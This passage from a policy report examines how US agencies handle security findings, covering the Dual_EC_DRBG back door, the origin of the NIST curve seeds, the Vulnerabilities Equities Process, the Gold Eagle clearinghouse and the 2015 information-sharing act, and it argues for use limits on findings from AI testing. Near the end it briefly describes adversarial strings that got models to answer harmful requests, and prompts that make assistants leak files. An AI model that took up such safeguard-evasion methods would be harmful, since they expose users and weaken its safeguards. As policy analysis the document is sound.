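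NIST also committed to wider public participation and said competitions were an especially powerful way to develop some standards. It had four cryptographers when it approved Dual_EC_DRBG and more than three times as many by 2019. It also hosts five or six visiting researchers a year, some sponsored by foreign governments.

An exact repeat would probably fail under this process. Cryptographers would see that the NSA had designed the generator and would ask how the agency chose Q. NIST now has more staff who could understand the question, and after 2013 it would find a secret answer very hard to defend.

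A less obvious weakness could still get through if the NSA knew of an attack that no outside expert had discovered. The design could then look sound and come with a full explanation. Expert reviewers in an open competition can also miss serious flaws, as they did with the HAWK signature scheme. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) attributes the discovery of the HAWK flaw to work with Mythos Preview. AI may therefore help outside reviewers find such flaws sooner, but it may also help the NSA find them first.

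The revised process has other gaps. It doesn't cover private payments to companies for choosing one approved algorithm over another, and written records may leave out telephone calls. The rules are NIST's own policy, so a later director could weaken them without asking Congress. Hiring more cryptographers was probably the most important reform, because staff have to recognise a warning before they can act on it, but budget cuts could easily reverse it.

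### The unexplained curve seeds

Dual_EC_DRBG's main version runs on P-256, one of a set of elliptic curves that NIST published in 2000. The NSA had supplied numbers, called seeds, for these curves too, again without explaining where they came from. The designers put each seed through a hash function and used the result to set part of the curve's equation. This prevented them from choosing the equation directly, but someone who knew of a secret class of weak curves could have tried many seeds until one produced such a curve.

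Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts the leading theory that Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, had generated the curves' seeds by hashing a joke about giving himself and a colleague a raise. Solinas died in 2023 without anyone recovering the sentence. Later that year, Filippo Valsorda offered about $12,000 for finding the source of the seeds.

In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude model had found how the NIST elliptic curve seeds were generated. The seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator that starts from a number the programmer chooses, in this case the time on the computer's clock. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) describes reproducing the result with his own program. For P-256, the clock read 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the designers used the 1,842nd seed the generator produced.

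This leaves little room for a back door. Even if the NSA could have chosen any second in 1997 or 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable curves for each, it would have had only about a billion (2^30) options. Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a way to reach a hypothetical class of weak curves by using 2^70 options. If a search needed that many attempts to succeed, a billion attempts would have about a one-in-a-trillion chance. Valsorda concludes that the result completely rules out their technique.

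The program produced about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and nobody knows why the designers skipped the others. Valsorda's estimate allows for this by giving the NSA 16 curves to choose from at each second. The finding concerns only whether the NSA planted a weakness in 1997, so it does not exclude a newer attack on elliptic curves in general, such as the one Valsorda suspected after the December warning.

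Most specialists already trusted the curves, but the lack of an explanation let suspicion persist for more than 25 years. The NSA could have prevented much of that suspicion by publishing a few lines of code in 2000. For Dual_EC_DRBG, a public method for generating Q could have prevented the back door as well as the suspicion.

### Borrowed expertise in AI testing

In the Dual_EC_DRBG case, the NSA gave NIST a flawed design, and NIST did not leak a company's secrets. A developer sharing safety findings mainly worries about information going the other way, from CAISI to the NSA. In both situations, the civilian agency needs enough expertise to question what the security agency tells it.

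An NSA evaluator might tell a CAISI tester that a success rate isn't enough to decide whether a model is covered under Executive Order 14409, and ask for the exploit. A tester who understands exploits could ask what the evaluator needs to establish and suggest a test that reveals less, but one who has reached the limit of their competence, as Kelsey had, may hand over the exploit. The NSA would then in effect decide what it received, even though the developer had chosen a civilian agency.

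Tests that the NSA helps write carry a similar risk. A simulated company network might copy the software and settings of a foreign ministry's network. CAISI would think it was measuring a model's general hacking ability, but the results would also show the NSA how to break into the real network. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but a tester without independent knowledge of such networks would struggle to notice the copying.

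A testing agreement could require the NSA to put its requests and proposed tasks in writing and explain where each task came from. CAISI would record why it accepted them, and a specialist with a security clearance but no ties to the NSA could check the explanations. This would slow testing, and some explanations would have to remain classified. CAISI would also need to pay for its own experts, as NIST did after 2013, to judge whether the explanations make sense.

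## The Vulnerabilities Equities Process as a model for AI findings

Several US government agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide together whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it for spying and hacking. The process dates from 2010, but the White House did not publish its full rules until November 2017. By then, The Washington Times (2017) reported, the government had lost control of secret hacking tools that others then used in large attacks.

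The VEP mainly governs the disclosure of flaws rather than their use, so it may not protect the flaws a developer reports from being exploited. The process can lead an agency to tell Microsoft about a flaw in Windows, but the published rules don't stop the agency from using the flaw until Microsoft fixes it.

### The 2017 charter, step by step

The charter applies to flaws in commercial, open-source and government software, and in industrial control systems. An agency must submit a flaw that is newly discovered and not publicly known. A flaw counts as publicly known once its vendor is aware of it, even if hardly anyone else is. The process then runs as follows:

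1. The agency sends the VEP's secretariat a description of the flaw, a list of the affected products and a recommendation to disclose the flaw or keep it. It must do this as soon as practicable, but there is no fixed deadline.
2. The secretariat alerts the other agencies within one business day.
3. Agencies with an interest in the flaw have five business days to agree or object. If one objects, the agencies concerned have another seven to look for a compromise.
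4. If they fail, the Equities Review Board decides, by a vote if necessary.
5. An agency that disputes the board's decision can take the dispute to the National Security Council system at the White House.
6. If the decision is to disclose, the submitting agency tells the vendor, within seven business days where possible. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders it every year.

The board meets monthly and has members from ten bodies: the departments of Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce, the CIA, the White House budget office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Commerce, CAISI's parent department, therefore has a say, as do the NSA and Cyber Command through Defense.

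The NSA also runs the secretariat, so it keeps the records and prepares the annual report. It probably submits more flaws than any other agency. Running the secretariat gives it no extra vote, but the other members depend on its paperwork. The charter puts the White House cybersecurity coordinator, or an equivalent successor, in charge of the process. The Trump administration eliminated the coordinator post in 2018, according to *It's Time to Reform the U.S. Vulnerabilities Equities Process*.

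The default is to disclose a flaw unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it. On the defensive side, the board considers how many people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a repair. It weighs these factors against the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement or military operations, and whether the agencies could get the same result another way. It also considers relations with industry and foreign partners. The charter assigns no weights to these factors. For the FreeBSD exploit that Carlini and colleagues described, the defensive case would be very strong, because the attacker doesn't need to log in and the maintainers want to fix the flaw. A board member could still vote to keep the flaw secret if it were the only way into a hostile army's servers.

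The board can choose options between full disclosure and complete secrecy. It can advise selected network owners on protecting themselves without describing the flaw, or limit how agencies use the flaw. Limits on use are the closest the charter comes to a purpose limit, but the board doesn't have to impose them.

### Flaws that never reach the board

The charter exempts flaws subject to "partner agreements and sensitive operations" from the process. Nondisclosure agreements and memoranda of understanding can both count as partner agreements. An agency with an exempt flaw records it internally and reports it to the head of the board. The other members learn only how many exempt flaws each agency has. The details of the exemption are in a classified annex, so outsiders can't tell how wide it is.

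The terms of a purchase can also keep a flaw out of the review process. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside firm to unlock an iPhone that had belonged to one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. The FBI said it had not bought the technical details of the method, so it had nothing to submit for review. CyberSecPolitics (2020), a security policy blog, argued that the government should give sellers firmer protection by telling them it will presume against releasing any flaw it buys. That presumption would suit a firm that sells the same flaw to several customers, but an AI developer usually reports a flaw to get it fixed.

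A flaw that the government learns of under an AI testing agreement could fall outside the process too. For example, if a model finds a flaw in FreeBSD during a CAISI test and the testing agreement requires CAISI to keep the results confidential, CAISI could treat it as a partner agreement and leave the flaw out of the review. The developer's confidentiality term would then make the repair it wanted less likely.

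If the developer has already told FreeBSD's maintainers, the flaw counts as publicly known and the board has nothing to decide. Telling the maintainers first is better for getting the flaw fixed, but they may take months to fix it, and no published VEP rule would prevent an agency from using the flaw in the meantime.

This is another reason to exempt reports to maintainers from an agreement's confidentiality terms and to ban operational use separately. The developer can also send its report to the maintainers before the government receives it, and publish a hash of the report to prove the date.

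### The disclosure record

In 2015 the NSA said it had historically disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that had gone through its internal review and were in products made or used in the United States. The rest included flaws that vendors had fixed before the agency told them and flaws it had kept secret for national security reasons. Reuters, citing current and former officials, reported at the time that the agency often used flaws in its own attacks before disclosing them.

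The next official figures covered the whole government. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports that the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 were flaws from earlier years that the government had reconsidered. So later reviews change some decisions, though about a quarter of the disclosures could have come in an earlier year. No figures for later years seem to be public.

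The number of flaws that vendors later patched is "unknown" because the intelligence agencies don't collect that figure. This is odd, since the charter requires an agency to alert the secretariat if a vendor is too slow to act.

The public can't tell from the 39 disclosures how many flaws the government kept. If it disclosed 91% of those it reviewed, it kept about four, but if it disclosed half, it kept 39. Zetter's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* explains that Congress's intelligence committees get a classified report on how many flaws agencies submitted and how many they excluded from review. The total stock may be fairly small. Fortune (2016) reported that Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, used interviews, public documents and budget figures to estimate that the NSA held only dozens of flaws.

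But even one flaw can do enormous damage. EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in the way Windows computers share files. The Washington Post reported that the agency used it for more than five years, and that officials had discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough to disclose. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) recounts that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began leaking the agency's attack tools in 2016. The NSA warned Microsoft, which patched the flaw in March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue in April.

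On 12 May, the WannaCry attack used the flaw to spread software that locked people's files and demanded payment. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and hospitals in England cancelled thousands of appointments. The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea. The NSA was not solely responsible, because the owners of the infected machines had not installed a repair that had been available for two months. But if the agency had reported the flaw years earlier, far fewer machines would still have been open to attack.

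A disclosure percentage gives EternalBlue the same weight as a bug in an obscure printer driver and omits how long an agency used each flaw. EternalBlue could even count as a disclosure, because the NSA eventually told Microsoft about it. A developer would learn more from the average time between discovery and disclosure, and from the number of flaws that agencies used before disclosing them. Kenway and Garcia (2021) conclude in *To Patch or Not to Patch* that the process lacks sufficient accountability, transparency and public trust.

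### Rediscovery

Keeping a flaw secret is more dangerous if someone else is likely to find it, which researchers call rediscovery. In 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied about 200 exploits from a private group that developed them. They estimated that others find and disclose about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection each year. The same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris put the yearly rate at 15% to 20%, using a larger set of flaws, mostly in browsers and phones. Neither estimate could include people who found a flaw and kept it secret, as a foreign intelligence agency would.

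At an annual rate of 5.7%, outsiders find five or six of 100 retained flaws in the first year. At an illustrative 30%, they find 30. If the rates stay constant, outsiders find about 25 of the original flaws within five years at the lower rate and about 83 at the higher one. Finding half takes them nearly 12 years at 5.7% and just under two years at 30%.

Nobody has published a reliable rediscovery rate for the AI era, but it has probably risen. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research, cites a forecast of about 66,000 newly catalogued flaws in 2026. In June, a witness told the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) that it should expect attackers to be using more previously unknown flaws developed with AI already. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) summarises an article by Melissa Hathaway that examines AI flaw-finding tools in both the United States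 and China. Models from different companies may also find many of the same flaws, because they learn from much of the same public code.

This weakens the case for keeping flaws secret. A flaw that stays secret for two years is less useful to an agency than one that stays secret for 12, and users of the flawed software are in danger sooner. An agency with a good model can also more easily find a replacement for a flaw it discloses.

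Disclosing a flaw is less useful if a model can find hundreds of others in the same program, because an attacker can simply use another. Disclosure also takes maintainers' time and can help attackers, who may study the repair and strike before users install it. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reports that hackers can now use AI to create exploits for new flaws within minutes. These are reasonable grounds for fixing the most dangerous flaws first and releasing repairs carefully, but they don't give an agency much reason to keep secret a flaw as serious as the one EternalBlue exploited. Each repair will also matter more once maintainers have dealt with the flaws that models find easily.

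In September 2026, Healey and Michael Daniel, who oversaw the VEP as President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, argued in *After the Flood* that the coming flood of AI-found flaws requires changes to how the government retains them for offensive operations.

The board could also use AI to measure the risk, by having testers run widely available models on the program that contains a retained flaw. If a model found the flaw within, say, 20 attempts, the agency would have to disclose it. The tests would need to run on government machines, because otherwise the model's maker might see the result. Finding the flaw would be strong evidence that it was unsafe to keep, but failing to find it wouldn't prove it was safe, since China's intelligence services may have a better model.

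### The AI cybersecurity clearinghouse

Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that Executive Order 14409 called for, opened on 14 July 2026. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The law firm Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* lists the NSA's director among the officials who make up the clearinghouse.

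Reports enter through VINCE, an online platform run by the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. Software removes duplicates, ranks the remaining reports, and passes them to the institute's CERT Coordination Center, whose analysts can contact the maker of the affected product. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, told Cybersecurity Dive that checking reports before they reach maintainers would provide "real value if it is executed well". Volunteer maintainers would benefit most, since a model can send them more reports than they can read.

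At the launch, the White House (2026) announced that Gold Eagle was already taking in reports of flaws. Officials were still building a way to distribute them without leaks. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. A month later, Moussouris warned that the coordination centre had too few analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months, and that hackers would see the database as a "bug jackpot". Alex Stamos, another security expert, opposed the new clearinghouse and wanted the government to restaff CISA instead, because Congress had already given it the job of raising awareness of flaws.

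CISA's position still looks weak. In November, Geller reported that the White House had left the agency out of a separate AI task force (*As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously*, 2026).

No published rule bars an agency from using a flaw reported to Gold Eagle before its maker repairs it. The order doesn't forbid this, and the VEP probably doesn't either. The VEP's charter exempts flaws that researchers intend to disclose quickly, which should include most of those Gold Eagle receives. A flaw is also exempt once the analysts have told its maker, because it then counts as publicly known.

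Protection may therefore depend on other rules. The law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) points companies to the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which limits what the government may do with shared threat data, and to any contract terms for taking part. Those terms could easily include a ban on operational use. The ban would matter most for the reports waiting in the queue, because an agency that can read a report could use the flaw during a two-month wait.

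It isn't public whether NSA staff can open VINCE reports on unrepaired flaws. They have a legitimate reason to help rank the reports, since they may know which flaws foreign hackers are already exploiting. But the agency could send that intelligence to the coordination centre and let the analysts there check it against the reports.

### Findings that have no patch

The VEP is less suited to AI findings that aren't software bugs. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found strings of odd-looking text that made openly available models answer harmful requests. The same strings often worked on closed models from OpenAI and Google, though rarely on Anthropic's. Suppose a tester at CAISI finds a newer method that works on most current models.

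A government lawyer could argue that the VEP doesn't cover a method of getting round AI safeguards. The charter excludes misuse of a product's ordinary features, and the method may take nothing more than an unusual prompt. If the board did accept the case, it would have to decide which of the affected developers to tell. Telling all of them would include competitors and foreign companies, and each would be another possible source of a leak. If the board told only American developers, users of the other models would remain exposed.

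The repair is also less definite. A developer might cut the method's success rate from 80% to 5% by adding a filter or retraining its model, but a slightly different prompt might bring it back up. Nobody can repair the copies of an open model that people have already downloaded, so publishing the method could do harm for as long as anyone uses them. A yearly review makes little sense without a clear point at which the problem is over.

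An intelligence agency might well want to keep such a method. It could use it to make a foreign ministry's AI assistant reveal documents, or to get a commercial model to help with hacking that its safeguards normally block. But a criminal could use the same method to get help with a weapon, and the NSA isn't the best judge of that danger.

### What an AI version would need

The VEP's basic structure is still useful because it makes agencies with different interests argue over a flaw before one of them decides to keep it secret. The table lists changes that would adapt the process to AI findings.

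| Matter | 2017 charter | AI version |
|---|---|---|
| What agencies submit | New flaws that the vendor doesn't know about | Any attack method from AI testing, including ways around safeguards, even if one developer knows |
| Testing agreements | Can place a flaw outside the process | Can't keep a finding out |
| Operational use | The board may limit it | Banned for findings that developers or researchers supplied |
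| Secretariat | The NSA | A body with no hacking mission |
| The finder's role | None | Submits a written opinion and learns the outcome |
| Who gets told | Usually the vendor | Every developer who can reduce the danger, with as little detail as each needs |
| When the case closes | The flaw is public, disclosed or otherwise dealt with | The repair is widely installed, or the method fails an agreed share of tests |
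| Review of retained findings | Yearly | Every three months, and whenever a much stronger model comes out |

A ban on use would matter more to a developer than any other change. It would cover only findings that developers or researchers supplied, so agencies could still use flaws they discovered themselves. The agencies would need dated records to show which flaws they had discovered.

Whoever finds a flaw deserves a role in the process because they usually understand it best. CyberSecPolitics made the same point about firms that sell flaws to the government, and wanted to include them in the discussion. War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, notes broader demands for private-sector representation, shorter retention and more frequent reassessment. But a developer shouldn't have a vote, since it may have a commercial reason to hide a weakness in its own model or expose one in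 a rival's.

More frequent reviews would reduce the danger. At a 30% yearly rediscovery rate, outsiders would find 30 of 100 retained flaws between yearly reviews, but only about nine between quarterly ones.

The board also can't discuss every finding at this scale. If agencies submitted 2,000 a year, a monthly meeting would have about 167 to consider. A version of the process for AI findings could disclose software flaws automatically unless an agency objected within five business days, and cap how many flaws each agency could keep. An agency at its cap would have to disclose one flaw before keeping another. The process shouldn't automatically disclose ways around safeguards, because someone has to decide which developers can use the information and which might leak it. The board would have time to consider these findings because there would be far fewer of them.

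## Use limits in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The VEP's published rules don't stop an agency from using a flaw that a company has reported, but the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 might. The act encourages companies to tell the government about threats to computer networks and restricts what agencies may do with the information. It comes closer than any other American law to setting a purpose limit on security findings.

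The restrictions apply to "cyber threat indicators" and to defensive measures, which are techniques for detecting or blocking attacks. An indicator is information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as an intruder's internet address, a security flaw or a way of exploiting one. DHS and DOJ's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* gives the example of a software publisher reporting a flaw in its own product. The FreeBSD report would almost certainly qualify as an indicator.

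### How an indicator reaches the NSA

Suppose an electricity company discovers that someone broke in through an unknown flaw in its file-transfer software. If it decides to tell the government, different rules apply at each step:

1. The company removes any personal information that it knows isn't directly related to the threat. It would delete customers' names from its logs but could keep the intruder's email address.
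2. It sends the indicator to Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a portal run by CISA, the cyber defence agency within the Department of Homeland Security. Nobody can then sue the company for sharing it, and agencies can't release it under freedom of information law.
3. CISA distributes the indicator to other agencies and, in many cases, to other companies. It needs the company's consent before telling other agencies who sent it.
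4. Each agency may use the indicator only for the purposes listed in section 105(d)(5) of the Act. Regulators can't use it to punish the company's lawful activities, though it may inform new security rules.

The think tank CNAS (2026) explains that the protection from lawsuits depends on using Homeland Security's channels, while the limits on publication and regulatory use apply more widely. A company that emailed its report straight to the NSA would therefore lose its protection from lawsuits, but the limits on publication and regulatory use would still apply.

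Congress was wary of letting the NSA run the system, so the Act barred the president from choosing the Defense Department, including the NSA, to host any second portal. But it also requires Homeland Security to pass indicators to the Defense Department automatically. IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), a review by seven inspectors general, lists the NSA among three Defense Department bodies that received indicators from the portal in 2023 and 2024.

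### The permitted uses

Section 105(d)(5) lets agencies keep, disclose and use indicators "solely for" the following:

- a cybersecurity purpose
- identifying a cybersecurity threat, including its source, or a security vulnerability
- responding to or preventing a specific threat of death, serious injury or serious economic harm, including terrorism and weapons of mass destruction
- responding to, investigating or preventing a serious threat to a child
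- preventing, investigating or prosecuting crimes that arise from one of those specific threats, as well as fraud, identity theft, hacking, espionage and the theft of trade secrets

A "cybersecurity purpose" means protecting an information system, or the information on it, from a cybersecurity threat or a security vulnerability. A separate clause forbids any use the Act doesn't list.

### Whether the Act bars offensive use

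The argument that the Act bars agencies from using shared reports to gather foreign intelligence starts with the word "solely", which limits them to a list of purposes such as protecting computer systems. Suppose the NSA used an electricity company's report to break into a foreign trade ministry and read its negotiating plans. That wouldn't protect any computer system, and gathering foreign intelligence isn't on the list. The list mentions espionage only as a crime for the government to prevent or prosecute.

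A government lawyer could still justify many kinds of hacking. Agencies may use an indicator to identify the source of a threat, and breaking into a foreign hacking group's server is one way to do that. The lawyer could also argue that disabling the server protects American networks, since the definition of a cybersecurity purpose isn't limited to protecting the defender's own systems. An operation against a terrorist's phone might count as preventing a specific threat of death. Section 108(m) preserves the defense secretary's existing authority over military cyber operations, so Cyber Command could argue that the limits don't bind it when it responds to a foreign attack.

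The Act probably bars agencies from using a shared flaw for ordinary espionage, but it leaves room for any operation that officials can describe as cyber defence or counterterrorism. The NSA and Cyber Command can describe much of their work against China, Russia, North Korea and Iran that way. No court appears to have ruled on the question. The limits include no specific rule on derivative use.

Enforcement is also weak. The Act calls for audits and for sanctions against officials who knowingly break the rules, but it gives companies no specific right to sue an agency for misuse. CISPA, an earlier bill that passed the House in 2013 but never passed the Senate, would have let people harmed by a deliberate violation claim damages from the government.

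### The dispute over criminal investigations

When Congress debated the Act, critics worried more about the FBI than about the NSA's hackers, because companies could hand over information without a warrant and investigators could then use it in cases that had little to do with network security. Senator Ron Wyden said that without adequate privacy protections, such legislation was "a surveillance bill by another name". The bill's sponsors, Senators Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein, replied that sharing was voluntary and that companies had to remove unrelated personal information. They also dropped serious violent felonies from the list of crimes that agencies could use the shared information to investigate.

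There is little evidence that prosecutors have relied on the Act. Senior prosecutors told the inspectors general that they couldn't recall using shared information as evidence in a criminal case. But the Justice Department doesn't count such cases, although the Act requires the inspectors general to report the number. The department says a case usually draws on several sources, so nobody can credit it to the Act alone. The prosecutors' answer also covered only evidence, so it doesn't rule out the use of an indicator as a lead.

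### What inspectors general have checked

The joint review found that every department had used and passed on shared information appropriately, and it made no recommendations. An earlier joint review also found the agencies' policies sufficient, according to the news site CyberScoop. The two reviews are the best public evidence that agencies comply with the Act, but they are weak evidence about hacking.

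The 2025 review counted a use as appropriate if it served the intended purpose of mitigating a threat, so an auditor who found the NSA exploiting a company's flaw for espionage should have reported it. But the published finding on the Defense Department is one sentence long and doesn't describe what any unit did with the indicators. The auditors interviewed officials and tested examples "as needed". They reported no attempt to check whether operational units had exploited any of the shared flaws, and no published review appears to have done so.

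They had reason to look, because some companies are in direct contact with an operational unit. The review lists Cyber Command among the bodies responsible for sharing threat information. It also describes a programme called UNDER ADVISEMENT, through which companies exchange this information with the command's Cyber National Mission Force, which carries out operations against foreign hackers.

Homeland Security's own inspector general has looked mainly at whether the portal works. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives these figures:

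| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Volume fell after 2020 largely because one federal agency stopped contributing. The Record reported that the agency had unspecified security concerns about moving information from its own system to the portal. Volume recovered in 2024 mostly because one cybersecurity company supplied more than four million items to each of the portal's federal and public collections. Without that company, the year's total would have been roughly two million.

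The inspector general blamed CISA's poor outreach for the small number of participants. The figures don't suggest that companies left because they feared offensive use. But a legal limit on use can do little to build trust if few companies use the system it covers. The inspector general asked 135 participants what they thought of the portal, and only ten replied. All ten were private organisations, and those interviewed found it useful.

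### Lapses and short extensions

Congress originally set the Act to expire on 30 September 2025. It has lapsed twice since then, from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Two short extensions carried the Act through September 2026, and a third moved its expiry to 11 December. On 8 December, House leaders introduced a spending bill that would fund the government through 19 March and extend the Act again, as Matishak reported in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (2026).

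If the Act lapses, its limits still apply to information the government obtained before the lapse, because the expiry clause makes an exception for it. The permitted uses therefore still apply to a flaw that a company reported in September 2025, but may not apply to one reported that October. To share a finding under use limits during a lapse, a developer would need a contract with its own use restriction, or would have to wait for the Act to be renewed.

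Michael Daniel, who once oversaw the VEP and now leads an association of companies that share threat information, has not seen "too much change" in sharing. He told Roll Call that the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting or expanding their sharing (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

Several proposals would extend the Act to 2035. Senator Gary Peters has two bills, one of which would also restore protection from lawsuits for the 2025 lapse. The House included an extension in its annual defence bill, and *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes banks and utilities lobbying to keep the extension. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Nextgov/FCW) reports that a June draft AI bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan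 also contains one.

Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate homeland security committee, has been the main obstacle to a long-term renewal. He wants any such renewal to bar officials from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. Matishak expects Senator Maggie Hassan to lead the committee when Democrats take control of the Senate next year. She co-sponsored Peters's bill, which would renew the Act unchanged and so keep the loopholes in its permitted uses. A long extension therefore looks more likely than it did.

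### Which AI findings count as indicators

The Act predates generative AI. Some AI findings fit its definitions easily, while others fall outside them because a cybersecurity threat has to endanger an information system or the information on it. No court or agency appears to have settled where the line falls, but these are the likeliest answers:

| Finding | An indicator? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A software flaw found by a model, with an exploit | Yes | The definition includes flaws and ways of exploiting them. |
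| The commands a model ran in a simulated attack | Partly | Some would reveal a method of exploitation. |
| A model's success rate on hacking tests | Probably not | It measures ability and doesn't identify a flaw or an attack. |
| A prompt that makes an AI assistant reveal private files | Yes | It defeats a control that protects information. |
| A prompt that gets weapon instructions from a model | Probably not | The safeguard protects people, not a computer system. |
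| Evidence that a model could help someone make a pathogen | No | The danger is biological. |
| Access to the model, or its weights | No | A model is not information about a threat. |

The Act defines a cybersecurity threat as an action that may lead to an unauthorised attack, and a test on the developer's own machines isn't one. It also excludes actions that only break a consumer product's terms of service, which is relevant to prompts that get round safeguards. A developer could argue for a wider reading, because the definition of a cyber threat indicator includes "any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat" and a success rate arguably describes how serious a threat the model poses.

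By contrast, the Act easily covers information about criminals who use AI to attack networks. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, describes an attacker who used AI agents to test malicious code against security products in June. A company that found the code could report it as an indicator. Daniel thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but wants Congress to add threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

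The use limits may also not cover flaws found under testing agreements, because they apply only to information that someone outside the federal government provides under the Act. If CAISI's testers use a developer's model to find a flaw themselves, the government may treat the flaw as its own discovery. The developer would then have no statutory say over how the government uses it, despite having supplied the model.

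### Amendments that would cover AI findings

Congress could close most of these gaps by adding a category called "AI safety findings" with its own rules:

- **Definition.** The category would include test results and records, ways around safeguards, and evidence of dangerous abilities in any field. It would also include flaws that government testers find with a developer's model.
- **Models.** The same use limits would apply to model access and weights that a developer provides for testing.
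- **Use.** No agency could use a finding, or an attack method derived from it, to enter a computer system without its owner's permission. Section 108(m) would not override this ban.
- **Distribution.** Developers could send findings to CAISI with the same protection from lawsuits as the portal gives, and name the agencies allowed to receive them.
- **Remedy.** An agency that broke the ban would have to report the flaw to its maintainers, and anyone harmed could claim damages.
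- **Expiry.** The ban would remain in force even if the rest of the Act lapsed.

Distribution needs its own rule because AIS was built to spread warnings quickly, and its participants include foreign governments and companies. Wide circulation is useful when a warning contains an intruder's internet address, which defenders can block at once, but dangerous when it contains an exploit that works on every unpatched FreeBSD server.

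Some of the Act's protections do not suit AI findings. If a developer reported that its model could help someone make a pathogen, the limit on regulatory use might stop a regulator from citing that report in an enforcement case. A company could then protect itself by reporting a danger instead of fixing it. Congress should therefore leave that limit out of the new category. It should also narrow the exemption from freedom of information law to protect attack methods and trade secrets but not a summary of the risk.

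Congress could apply the use limits to compulsory testing as well as voluntary sharing. *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government*, in the U.S. Code, shows that Congress has already used the "solely for" wording in a separate law on reporting cyber incidents. Congress could add the stricter ban to Senator Warner's bill on NSA testing of AI models.

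## PRISM, Section 702 and company transparency reports

The evidence on whether agencies obey purpose limits is much better for Section 702 than for the 2015 Act. Section 702 is a surveillance law that officials might also try to use on AI companies. Agencies may search and share the foreigners' messages they collect under it only for certain purposes, and since 2008 judges and government lawyers have been checking whether they comply.

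### How the collection works

Agencies don't need a separate court order for each person they target under Section 702. According to the annual statistics from ODNI (2026), officials must reasonably believe that a target is outside the United States and is not a "U.S. person", a term that covers permanent residents as well as citizens. They must also expect the target to have, receive or communicate foreign intelligence. Collection then works like this:

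1. Once a year, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence tell the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court what kinds of intelligence they want, such as information on terrorism or foreign governments. They also submit rules for choosing targets, handling the data and searching it.
2. The court, which has eleven federal judges, decides whether the plan and the rules comply with the law and the Constitution. Its approval lasts for up to a year.
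3. An analyst at the NSA or the FBI picks an email address or phone number that a target uses and records why it qualifies.
4. Under a directive from the government, the company hands over the messages.

The court doesn't approve individual targets. The NSA chooses them, and Justice Department lawyers review its choices afterwards. There were about 350,000 targets in 2025, up from about 269,000 in 2023.

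The court sometimes rejects the government's plans. In February 2025 it rejected one to collect intelligence on drug trafficking because the NSA's and CIA's rules didn't spell out the stricter standard that the law sets for information about Americans. The government rewrote the rules and got approval in April. Nobody outside the agencies reviews their rules for AI safety findings in this way before a developer hands findings over.

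The public learned about PRISM in June 2013, when the Guardian and the Washington Post published NSA slides that Edward Snowden had leaked. PRISM was the NSA's name for collection from nine internet companies, including Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Apple. One slide said the data came "directly from the servers", but the companies denied giving the government direct access. A year later the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, largely supported them, explaining that the government sends a company an address and the company must supply the matching messages. The denials were mostly accurate, but they could easily lead readers to think the companies handed over very little.

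### Purpose limits on data the agencies already hold

Minimisation rules limit how agencies keep, use and pass on information about Americans. For example, in reports, analysts normally replace an American's name with "a U.S. person" unless readers need the name to understand the intelligence. Under the querying rules, anyone searching the stored messages must be looking for foreign intelligence and have a specific factual reason to expect to find some.

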